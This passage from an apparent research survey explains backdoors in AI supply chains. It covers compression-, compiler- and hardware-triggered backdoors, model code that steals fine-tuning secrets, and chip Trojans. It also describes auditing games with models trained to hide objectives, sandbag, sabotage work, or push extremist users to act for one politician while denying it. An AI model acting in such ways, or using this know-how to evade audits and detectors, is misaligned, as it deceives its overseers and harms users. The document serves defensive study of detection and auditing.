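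The attack worked across five compression methods and also with settings the researchers had not prepared it for. Inspecting the adapter's weights was little help, because their statistics stayed close to those of a harmless adapter. Li and colleagues recommend testing each adapter before and after compressing the base, with the customer's own settings, and comparing both sets of answers with the correct ones. The customer has to repeat the test whenever the settings change. The test can reveal the backdoor only if its questions include the kind of request the attacker targeted.

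### Compilers and different machines

Companies also compile models, which means translating them into instructions that run quickly on a particular chip. The compiler may reorder the arithmetic. This would make no difference with exact numbers, but computers round. In the usual 64-bit format,

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

because the format has no room for the extra 1 next to so large a number. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) exploits such small differences. In tests with six models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware, the prepared models behaved like clean ones before compilation. Afterwards the trigger worked every time, and answers to clean inputs were unchanged. Thompson had to tamper with his compiler, but here the compilers were honest and the attacker prepared only the model.

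The same study examined 100 models in real-world use and found natural triggers in 31 of them, although nobody had planted any. An investigator who sees a model behave differently after compilation therefore cannot conclude that someone tampered with it.

Whether a backdoor activates can depend on the hardware running the model. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), the security company CertiK loaded identical weights onto an NVIDIA graphics processor and an Apple computer. The backdoor stayed dormant on the NVIDIA processor but ran a command on the Apple computer. CertiK advises customers to audit a model on the hardware where they will use it, which would mean a separate audit for each kind of machine.

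### Code that comes with the model

A program must load a model's weights before they can be used, and models with unusual designs often come with their own program. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generating models on Hugging Face require users to run such code. They cite a count of more than 45,000 repositories, across five platforms, with model code that runs automatically. None of the platforms isolates that code from the rest of the user's system.

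The researchers imagined a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model offline on its own computers to keep its data private. The backdoored code searches the training text for passwords, telephone numbers and similar secrets, and makes the model memorise them. Once the company offers the model to customers, the attacker extracts the secrets by sending the model specially worded requests.

In tests on three tasks with invented secrets, the attacker recovered more than 98 per cent of the secrets exactly. The models scored at most 3 per cent lower on their intended tasks than after honest fine-tuning. Training took 13.8 per cent longer, which a company would hardly notice without an earlier run for comparison. An audit of the downloaded weights could not have prevented the theft, because the code plants the backdoor during the company's own training and the downloaded weights need not contain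 anything malicious.

Li and colleagues then checked whether inspecting the code would reveal the backdoor. They ran four static scanners, which examine files without executing them, and got no alerts. ModelScan checks weight files, which contained little for it to find. The other three look mainly for known warning signs, such as a command that executes arbitrary text, but this backdoor used the kind of arithmetic found in any training program.

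Language models did no better. Gemini 3 Pro reviewed the code 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and none of the 30 reviews identified a backdoor or the theft of training data. The reviews did note that the code was odd. A typical one rated the risk to data integrity as high because one component interfered with training in a non-standard way. But it misidentified the component as a clumsy attempt to keep training stable, suggested making it optional, and praised the project's "high level of security awareness".

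The instructions asked for a routine safety review and did not mention backdoors. That is realistic for an unsuspecting buyer, but the experiment does not show what the same models would have found if told to look for stolen data. The auditors of the Lazarus checkpoints, by contrast, knew they were looking for tampering. Li and colleagues accept that an expert who traced the data through the program by hand might find the backdoor.

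The reviewers were reading ordinary Python, so the difficulty of reading neural networks can't explain these 30 failures. In the D-Link router, a single comparison with a secret string revealed the backdoor, but here the malicious purpose was visible only in how several files worked together, and the reviewers could find an innocent explanation for each part.

Attackers can also tamper with the general-purpose software a model relies on. In *DiffusionHijack*, You, Zheng and colleagues (2026) took over the random-number generator used by image models and could control what picture they produced while the model file remained identical to the official release.

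Li and colleagues found that one training method, differential privacy, completely stopped the theft of secrets. It limits how much a model can learn from any single example. But it also removed more than half of the improvement the company had hoped to gain from fine-tuning, and the malicious code could switch it off. The researchers' most direct advice is to refuse by default to run code supplied with a model, which would block nearly half of the most popular models until someone had reviewed their code.

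## Experiments: backdoors in chips

A customer who refuses untrusted code and audits the weights still has to run the model on a chip that someone else made. Engineers write most of a chip's design in a hardware description language, which looks like program code, and license ready-made blocks of circuitry for common jobs. Design software turns this code into logic gates and lays out the gates and the wires between them. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to order, manufactures the chip from this layout. Other companies may package, test and distribute the chips. Most chips also need firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls them.

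Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues (2025) point out in *SALTY* that NVIDIA, Apple and AMD all rely on outside foundries. They list the supplier of a licensed block, an employee of the design company and the foundry as possible sources of a hardware Trojan. Whoever controls the design software could add one too, and an attacker who controls the firmware can change what the chip does without touching its circuits.

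An attacker has fewer options as the chip nears completion. A supplier can write a Trojan of almost any size into a licensed block, although a reviewer may read the code. A foundry normally receives only the layout, so it would have to find room there for extra gates and run wires to them. Photographs of the finished chip can reveal both the gates and the wires.

### Trojans that add almost nothing

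*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) described a Trojan that adds no gates or wires. Chip makers mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to control how it conducts. Using the wrong type of dopant in a few transistors can hold a gate's output at 1 whatever its input, without changing any of the visible wiring.

The researchers applied this to a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, which computers use to make encryption keys. The generator takes an unpredictable 128-bit number c and encrypts it with an unpredictable key K, using the standard cipher AES:

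r = AES_K(c)

The Trojan fixes every bit of K and all but n bits of c. The result r still looks random because the cipher scrambles whatever it receives, but an attacker who knows the fixed bits has only 2ⁿ possibilities to try. If n is 32, that is about four billion instead of 3.4 × 10³⁸. The altered generator passed its own built-in test and NIST's tests for randomness. The Trojan has no trigger and is always active, but only someone who knows the fixed bits can exploit it.

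Becker and colleagues expected inspectors with microscopes to miss the change. A year later, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) reported in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope shows which type of dopant a transistor contains. But they used a chip made for the purpose, and Becker and colleagues had thought it impractical to check the millions of transistors in a large design.

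The A2 Trojan, which Yang, Hicks and colleagues presented in 2016, needs as little as one extra gate. Each time a chosen wire switches between 0 and 1, a little charge flows into a capacitor, but the charge leaks away if the wire switches only occasionally. A program that switches the wire often enough fills the capacitor, which then sets the bit that gives a program full control of the processor. The researchers had a processor made with this backdoor, and the attack worked, while ordinary test programs did not trigger it. Digital simulation is poorly suited to finding the trigger because it treats every signal as 0 or 1 and ignores charge that builds up gradually.

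### A backdoor split between model and chip

A circuit that could recognise a sticker on a stop sign by itself would be large and conspicuous. In *HAMLOCK*, Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025) left the recognition to the neural network and put the payload in the chip. They edited one neuron of an image classifier to become strongly active only when a small square appeared in the picture. By itself, the edited classifier still gave the right answer. On a chip with the Trojan, a small circuit monitored that neuron and raised the score of the attacker's chosen answer above all the others when the neuron became active. A second version monitored three neurons in different layers and acted only when all three were active.

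They tested three network designs on four sets of images. With the Trojan, the single-neuron version always worked, and the three-neuron version worked on 93 to 100 per cent of images with the trigger. Without the Trojan, the edited networks gave the attacker's answer at most 0.6 per cent of the time. Accuracy on clean images fell by less than three percentage points.

Two detectors that examine a network's internal activity did no better than chance on the edited networks, though they caught 81 to 100 per cent of triggered images when the whole backdoor was in the weights. Two scanners for backdoored models missed the split backdoor, but they also missed the ordinary one, so their failure does not show that splitting helped.

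The evidence about the chip is weaker. Amgain and colleagues used design software to estimate the Trojan's size in a 45-nanometre process. (Chip generations are labelled this way, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) The Trojan added at most 0.1 per cent to the chip's area and did not slow it down. It usually added less than 0.05 per cent to power use, but 3.4 per cent in one compact design. The researchers call the Trojan undetectable in hardware, but they made no chip and ran no hardware tests. In 2013 Becker and colleagues wrote that power measurements and similar methods can detect Trojans down to between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the chip's size. A Trojan that takes up 0.1 per cent of the area is near that limit, so a hardware test would be needed to show whether it can be detected.

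### The same attack on language models

Raising one score is enough to control a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list. A language model has to write a whole response that fits the prompt. Amgain, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, therefore divided the payload between model and chip as well. Their attack has three steps:

1. An edit to the weights makes certain pairs of the model's internal numbers fall in a particular order when the trigger appears, for example with the first number of each pair larger than the second.
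2. The chip compares up to eight such pairs. If all of them are in the right order, it overwrites a few other internal numbers with unusually large values.
3. These values act as a key. A second edit has taught the model to respond to them with the attacker's chosen behaviour.

On an untampered chip, nothing supplies the key, so the model answers normally. The researchers had first tried a single strongly active neuron, as in HAMLOCK. When the signal was strong enough for the chip to detect 98 per cent of triggers, a detector called WeightWatch flagged 87.5 per cent of the triggered prompts. Comparing pairs avoids this problem because none of the numbers has to be unusual.

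The table shows how often the payload appeared in response to prompts with the trigger, in per cent.

| Model | Payload | Trusted hardware | Chip with Trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Refuse harmless requests | 3.3 | 99.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Comply with harmful requests | 3.1 | 82.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Refuse harmless requests | 9.4 | 99.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Comply with harmful requests | 0.0 | 82.0 |

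The attack also worked on a model with 70 billion weights, between 78 and 96 per cent of the time depending on the payload.

A chip's control signals differ depending on whether it is processing the prompt or generating the answer. Amgain and colleagues used this difference to make a backdoor that responds only to the model's own words. For example, if a user asked for a recommendation and the model named a certain company, that name could be the trigger. This version worked in at least 99.7 per cent of tests, and a filter on users' prompts would have missed the trigger. But it also made Qwen2.5-3B refuse 17.4 per cent of ordinary requests, up from 10.4 per cent on trusted hardware. A customer who ran the same harmless prompts on two kinds of machine might notice the difference.

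WeightWatch did no better than chance on the split backdoor, though it caught every triggered prompt when the weights contained the whole backdoor. A scanner designed to recover unknown triggers from the weights failed every time, and further training meant to remove backdoors left the attack at least 84 per cent effective. But BEAT, which looks for unusual changes in how a model refuses requests, caught 93 to 97 per cent of triggered prompts when the model began complying with harmful requests from the first word. When the researchers delayed the payload by 32 tokens, that rate fell to between 5 and 9 per cent, about the same as the share of clean prompts BEAT flagged.

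The researchers assessed the circuit's size and power use on a much smaller system, a design that runs a toy language model with 260,000 weights on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. The Trojan added four logic elements to about 233,000 and raised the estimated power use by 0.07 per cent. Four seems too few, because each element takes at most six input bits and comparing two 32-bit numbers involves 64. The design software probably saved some elements elsewhere. In simulation, up to 100,000 random inputs did not activate the payload. The researchers argue that known hardware scanners would miss the circuit too, but they did no physical tests.

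An engineer who read this chip's design would see the comparisons but could not tell what they were for without knowing what the model's internal numbers mean. The model's unreadable weights therefore help hide the circuit's purpose, but a reviewer could still see the circuit and ask why a chip that multiplies matrices should ever replace a model's numbers with fixed ones.

### A Trojan added by the design software

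FINN is an open-source program that turns a trained network into an FPGA accelerator, a circuit specialised for running that network. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) altered FINN so that it added a Trojan to the code it generated for the network's last layer. As with Thompson's compiler, the user's own material stayed clean, and so did the trained weights.

The trigger was a count, so some versions of the Trojan corrupted every fifth answer and others corrupted every answer from the fifth onwards. The payload raised or lowered one class's score, or swapped the scores of two classes. Ahmed and colleagues ran the accelerators on a PYNQ-Z1, a small development board. The worst version gave the same answer every time, which cut accuracy from 93.0 to 10.1 per cent on handwritten digits and from 84.2 to 10.0 per cent on small photographs. The mildest version cut accuracy by 0.9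 percentage points.

The Trojan hardly changed the speed, and power use stayed within nine milliwatts of the clean design. It increased the number of logic elements by up to 6.7 per cent in the digit reader and 2.5 per cent in the larger photo classifier. This is far more extra logic than the split backdoors needed, and someone with a clean copy of FINN could find the difference by regenerating the accelerator.

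FINN's own check missed the Trojan because it simulates the circuit on a single input and resets it before each check, so the count never reaches five. Anyone who ran a dozen test images on the board would have noticed the worst version, but an attacker could set the count far higher. The attacker has little control over which answers go wrong, since this trigger depends only on how many inputs the circuit has processed.

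### Circuits made to wear out

Time can also be a trigger. In *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition*, Heidary and Joardar (2026) exploited the fact that numbers can be added in any order with the same result. The circuits that multiply numbers in an AI chip consist largely of adders, which each add three bits. Swapping two of an adder's input wires does not affect its results, but it changes which transistors wear out.

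One common type of transistor ages while its input is 0, and switches more slowly as it ages. If one of an adder's inputs is 0 more often than another, swapping them moves the wear to different transistors. The attacker chooses swaps that concentrate the wear on the slowest path through the multiplier. Once that path slows by more than manufacturers allow for normal ageing, some results arrive too late and the chip uses wrong numbers.

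Heidary and Joardar simulated this in a 22-nanometre process, with an allowance for four years of normal ageing. When they rewired every adder in an 8-bit multiplier, 16 per cent of all possible multiplications could fail after four years. When they rewired only the slowest path, the accuracy of an image classifier using 16-bit multipliers fell from 86 to 56 per cent. The largest loss in any test was 64 percentage points. BERT, a small language model, lost about 15 points when classifying sentiment.

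The attack adds almost no area, because it only moves wires. Heidary and Joardar argue that the chip would pass the factory's tests, since its logic is correct and it starts out fast enough, but they did not run such tests. They note that rewiring more adders makes a visual inspection more likely to find the change. Becker and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that an attacker who relies on wear-out cannot predict exactly when a chip will fail, and can usually only disable it.

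FINN-Tro is the only one of these attacks on AI accelerators that ran on a physical chip. The study of HAMLOCK excludes general-purpose graphics processors, which do much of the computing in data centres. Heidary and Joardar expect their attack to work on graphics processors too, but did not simulate one.

### Flipped bits in memory

However, researchers have changed a model's weights on a real graphics card without any Trojan. Memory chips store bits as electric charges, arranged in rows. Reading one row many times rapidly can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, an effect called Rowhammer. This is a vulnerability rather than a backdoor, but an attacker who can run a program on the same machine may be able to use it to alter a model in memory, while the file on disk stays unchanged and still matches its published hash.

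Flipping a single bit can greatly change a model's weight. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format in which five of the bits encode a power of two. For a weight of 0.5, those five bits are 01110. Flipping the first one gives 11110, which changes the weight to 32,768. Ahmed and colleagues cite work on FPGAs in which errors in the most significant bits of the weights severely reduced accuracy.

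Flipping carefully chosen bits can also produce the effect of a backdoor. Rakin, He and Fan reported in 2020 that changing 84 bits out of 88 million in an image classifier's weights made it give the attacker's chosen answer for 92 per cent of images with a trigger. In 2025 Lin, Qu and Saileshwar flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation graphics card, and showed that a single flip could ruin a classifier's accuracy. Error-correcting memory, which can repair a single flipped bit, makes the attack harder. Amgain and colleagues consider Rowhammer less dependable than a hardware Trojan because it relies partly on chance and needs access to the machine while it is running.

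### Comparing a chip with its design

Inspectors can look for a Trojan by photographing a chip and comparing it with its design file. In 2023, *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, tested how well this works on four generations of chips. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains that the researchers could not add Trojans to finished chips, so one of them altered the design files instead. The others then looked for the mismatches, ten per chip, without knowing where they were. All the mismatches involved cells, which are standard building blocks of a few gates. Some cells were missing from the altered design, as if a foundry had added them to the chip, and others did not match those on the chip.

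| Chip generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 |

The inspectors found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were replaced cells on the newest chip, a 28-nanometre design, where similar cells were hard to tell apart in the images. False alarms were rare compared with the number of cells, but only 7 of the 367 cells flagged on that chip differed from the design. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms across the four chips. The researchers expect a clean room, a better microscope and improved software to help.

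This method can only detect differences between a chip and its design. Puschner and colleagues assumed that the design was clean and that any tampering would happen at the foundry or in transport. If a Trojan arrived in a licensed block or through software like the altered FINN, the chip would still match its design. The images also covered only the lowest layers of the chip, where the cells are, so they would probably not show a wear-out attack that swapped wires higher up.

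Software can search a chip's design for Trojans. Mahfuz and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise the wires that belong to a Trojan without comparing the design to a Trojan-free version. On 16 standard test circuits, it found on average 98.5 per cent of the Trojan wires and wrongly flagged 1.9 per cent of the others. Most of the false alarms came from small circuits. But in a design with a million wires, even one false alarm per thousand would leave engineers with a thousand harmless wires to check. Searching the design also cannot reveal anything a foundry adds later.

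Imaging also destroys the chip, because inspectors have to remove silicon to reach the cells. A company can examine only a sample, so it has to assume the rest of the batch is the same. Less destructive methods compare a chip's power use, timing or heat with those of a clean reference chip. But Becker and colleagues explain that confirming a reference is clean usually requires taking chips apart and photographing them.

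Data-centre processors would be much harder to inspect than these four chips. They are made with newer processes than the 28-nanometre one, so their features are smaller, and the largest cover about 800 square millimetres. Puschner and colleagues examined just under one square millimetre of their 28-nanometre chip. At the same speed, a single microscope would need about 30,000 hours, or more than three years, to photograph one of the largest processors.

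## Blind audits that question the model

Puschner and colleagues tested their chip inspectors by having one researcher alter the design files and the others look for the changes. An auditing game works the same way with a language model. A red team trains the model to do something undesirable, and a blue team has to identify that behaviour without knowing how the red team trained it. The organisers decide beforehand how much time the blue team gets, what it knows, and whether it may only query the model or also read its weights and training data. They know the right answer, so they can score the audit, which nobody can do with an ordinary commercial model.

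In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective. They had trained it to write whatever would be overrated by the reward model, the program that scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, and then trained it not to admit this. Three teams, which had the weights and the training data, worked out the objective. They searched the data, prompted the model in unusual ways, and used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that breaks a network's activity down into patterns a person can label. The fourth team failed with black-box access, meaning it could only query the model. Direct questions never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, as Lamerton and Roger (2026) note in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. One team's failure is weak evidence that black-box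 access is insufficient, particularly since that team lacked the training data as well as the weights.

A person who has learned the answer cannot play the same game again, so Anthropic built AI agents to play it many times. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents often fixated on an early guess. When another agent combined the findings of many running in parallel, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to finding the objective. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic also used this game to develop them.

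### Harder games and larger ones

Marks and colleagues gave their teams no clean models, so a team could not lose by being too suspicious. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included clean models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. Their red team supplied five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless. The red team also gave some of its models odd habits as decoys, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

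In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could query the models and examine their internal activity. It classified one model out of five correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three harmless models as sandbaggers. The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model's real answers, which made their failures look like ordinary inability. In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could also train the models briefly, and it classified two out of five correctly.

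Training on a single correct worked example brought both sandbaggers back to full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training anyway, much as Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues would treat every model without first looking for a backdoor. Taylor and colleagues warn that models locked with a password may be easier to restore than other sandbaggers. The scores come from a single blue team and are only a rough guide. These sandbaggers showed their unwanted behaviour on every affected test that lacked the password, so they should have been easier to catch than a backdoor.

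Auditors do much better when a model doesn't try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. Three of the five models tested sabotaged the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and the other two were harmless. Petri, the tool in which one language model questions another, produced about 2,100 conversations. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and identified all five correctly.

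Petri's overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of single conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage, but the averages and the final report lost these cases among many milder oddities. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores. A payload that appears in one conversation out of thousands could be lost in an average in the same way.

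*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including flattery and a slant towards Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models admitting it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. The researchers counted an audit as a success if any guess was right.

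| Tool given to the agent besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second model writes many raw texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up conversations in which the audited model writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| A second model writes the opening words of many answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations with Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

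The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers had trained the model as on which tool it used. It succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker concealment training. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger concealment training, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

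Many of the 14 behaviours appear in ordinary conversation, so they are easier to find than a backdoor. One was more like a backdoor, because the model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. But when the model had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which showed the agent what to test. A model can therefore sometimes reveal its own trigger. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one of the two versions with weaker concealment training, and in 14 of 16 on the other. *AuditBench* does not measure false alarms, since every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent was not penalised for nine wrong guesses.

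### A loyalty to one politician

In *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the "principal" is the person or organisation that a secret loyalty serves. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts these loyalties by how wide a range of conditions activates them and how freely the model chooses what to do. An ordinary backdoor, with a fixed trigger and a fixed payload, is at the low end of both measures. Lamerton and Roger built models that fall between an ordinary backdoor and a broad loyalty. The models encouraged users to take harmful action when those users held extreme views that would benefit a particular politician if acted on. Otherwise they behaved like standard assistants.

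They fine-tuned three versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, on about 60,000 invented conversations. In some, used as counterexamples, the user lacked the extreme views or supported somebody else, and the model refused to help. In new conversations that met the condition, the loyalty appeared 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 per cent of the time. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without the extreme views and 1 per cent of those about another politician. When a model with 7 billion weights was trained without counterexamples, those rates were 22 and 19 per cent, so the counterexamples made the loyalty harder to come across by accident.

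The audit used five fixed techniques, all of them black-box:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty;
- writing the first words of its answer for it;
- writing the start of a private note in which it plans its answer;
- giving it raw text to continue, without the usual chat format;
- letting it write both sides of a conversation.

Lamerton and Roger wrote ten prompts for each technique and ran each prompt three times. They repeated the audit with different amounts of advance knowledge. The table gives the best result any technique achieved on any of the three models.

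| Level | What the auditor knew | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The same, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the politician it favours | 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | Not scored as an audit |

At the first three levels, none of the 1,350 responses from these models revealed the loyalty. The 17 per cent at level 4 was five of 30 responses, when the auditor questioned the middle-sized model directly. At that level, the auditor still found nothing with eight of the 15 combinations of model and technique. At level 5, the auditor has nothing left to discover and can only confirm the loyalty.

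Petri did no better, though it ran 20 conversations with each model at each level. Its scores for the trained models were close to those for clean ones at the first four levels, and researchers who read the conversations from the first three levels saw no sign of the loyalty.

The audit may have failed partly because the loyalty activated less reliably in Petri's conversations than in test conversations that resembled the training data. That unreliability would also make the loyalty less useful to an attacker. Lamerton and Roger expect that better training data could make it more reliable. Their earlier online post, also called *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, adds that a more reliable loyalty might be easier to detect.

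### Checking the conversations it learned from

Examining the training data worked much better than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger mixed their poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions and trained a new model on each mixture. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of conversations that met the condition. No fixed technique detected it more than 3.3 per cent of the time, even at level 4. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each mixture on a five-point scale of concern.

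| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | How many of those were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

A person reading the top-rated conversations would have found a poisoned one almost immediately, and its content was blatant enough to justify an investigation. The check would be harder if poisoned conversations were rarer. In each sample, two clean conversations, roughly 2 per cent of the clean ones, also received the top rating. At that rate, a monitor would flag about 20,000 of every million clean conversations. Lamerton and Roger also acknowledge that an attacker could write data with no suspicious content, as Draganov and colleagues did.

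However, this loyalty took about 60,000 conversations to reach 70 per cent, whereas a simple backdoor, in which a fixed phrase set off a fixed reply, worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that broader loyalties would probably also need more data than simple backdoors, which gives a filter more chances to catch some of it.

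### Why questions miss a planted behaviour

An auditor who does not know the trigger has to guess it. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing every plausible principal with every plausible condition, but consider an exhaustive search too expensive. With 25 principals, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the auditor would need 50,000 conversations, and would still fail if either list left out the right entry.

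Asking the model to explain itself avoids the guessing only if the model can answer accurately. A model trained on demonstrations learns what to write in certain conversations, but it may not learn to describe that rule, and Lamerton and Roger's models were trained only on demonstrations. In *AuditBench*, models trained on descriptions of their own behaviour admitted it more readily than models trained on demonstrations. Even so, Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models often admitted the behaviour when asked, until further training taught them not to. A denial is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent, because the model may be unable to describe it or may have learned to deny it.

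Auditors also have to rule out innocent explanations. At level 5, human readers saw the loyalty in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of Petri's conversations with the small, medium and large models. But they also saw what looked like the same loyalty in 70 per cent of conversations with the smallest clean model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* explains that less capable models often give harmful help when pressed, no matter who would benefit.

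Changing the politician's name helps to separate the two cases. When the auditor knew the condition, the five fixed techniques drew out the behaviour in 18 per cent of attempts for the real principal and 4 to 8 per cent for four others. The comparison can confirm a suspicion, but the auditor must already suspect a particular person.

### Loyalties that act more often

A broad loyalty should be easier to encounter than a narrow trigger. If it affects one conversation in 100, the chance that 300 random conversations include at least one affected conversation is

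1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

For a trigger that occurs in one conversation in ten million, the auditor would need about 30 million conversations for the same chance. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) accordingly judges that today's black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, but that one activated by a password would be very hard to catch. The paper is a self-described rough research note, and it expects the first judgement to change as models get better at keeping secrets.

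The list of likely principals is also much shorter than the list of possible triggers. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* puts the number of high-priority principals at about 25, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 counting technical insiders. An auditor could test for loyalty to each in turn. This looks less promising for narrow loyalties, because the auditors at level 4 already had the right name and still usually found nothing. For broad loyalties, each test takes a lot of work, because the auditor has to compare many situations in which the principal could gain with similar ones in which somebody else could.

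A broadly loyal model might also judge that acting during an audit is too risky. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests that the model would still have to consider whether to act, and that this deliberation might leave traces in its internal activity. This has not been tested on a broadly loyal model, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists as an open question whether current methods can build one.

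The agenda does describe one undisclosed leaning in a commercial product. In July 2025, people found that Grok 4, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from information the model had about who made it.

### The dispute over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Auditors cannot test every input, so they choose those that seem relevant, and a backdoor's trigger may not be among them. A developer who knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors also cannot tell from queries alone whether a harmless answer came from the model or from a filter that blocked a harmful one.

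White-box access lets auditors search more efficiently for inputs that make the model misbehave, study its internal activity and fine-tune it to bring out dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access to the training data, code, documentation and results of the developer's own tests. To address the risk of leaks, they propose letting auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's system without being able to copy the weights.

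Google took the opposite side in 2021, claiming while lobbying on a draft of the EU's AI Act that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more limited case, arguing that queries work on any kind of model, carry fewer risks than stronger access, and show how the system would actually behave. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when auditors need more, so it does not contradict Casper and colleagues.

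*AuditBench* offers stronger evidence that queries are useful, since its three best tools relied on them alone. White-box tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger concealment training. However, the agent often failed to use good evidence, so a better investigator might gain more from the same tools. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to the format of programming tests, which was directly relevant to the planted behaviour, but the agent kept asking generic questions. The best black-box tools also relied on forms of prompting that a company renting a model may not be able to use, such as raw text without the chat format.

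The games more clearly support Casper and colleagues' case for giving auditors access to training data and permission to train the model. Searching the data helped Anthropic's agents, checking it exposed the loyalty to the politician, and training on a single example restored the sandbagging models' performance. A company that downloads an open-weight model can train it but seldom receives the original training data.

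## Detectors that look inside the model

That company does have the weights, however, so it can run software that searches the model for a backdoor. Such detectors may examine the weights, the activity inside the running model, or how its answers change. Each relies on assumptions about how the attacker worked, and those assumptions largely determine which backdoors it can find.

### Working backwards to the trigger

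In 2019 Wang and colleagues introduced Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger of a backdoored image classifier. For each answer the classifier can give, a program searches for a patch that produces that answer on a whole set of clean images. It tries to make this sum as small as possible:

share of images that give a different answer + λ × size of the patch

The number λ sets how heavily the search penalises large patches. It takes a large patch to make a road-sign network without a backdoor classify every sign as a speed limit, but if the network has a backdoor for that answer, a patch the size of a Post-it note may be enough. When one answer needs a far smaller patch than the others, the network is suspect, and the patch is a rough copy of the trigger.

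This works because a classifier has few answers to try, and because a program can change a pixel's brightness in tiny steps and keep the steps that help. Neither is true of a model that writes text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* (2025) that a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can write 32,000⁷, or about 3 × 10³¹, different seven-token sequences, any of which could be the payload. A program also can't change a word in tiny steps. When the researchers adapted earlier search methods to language models, the searches repeatedly lost progress and seldom settled on an answer.

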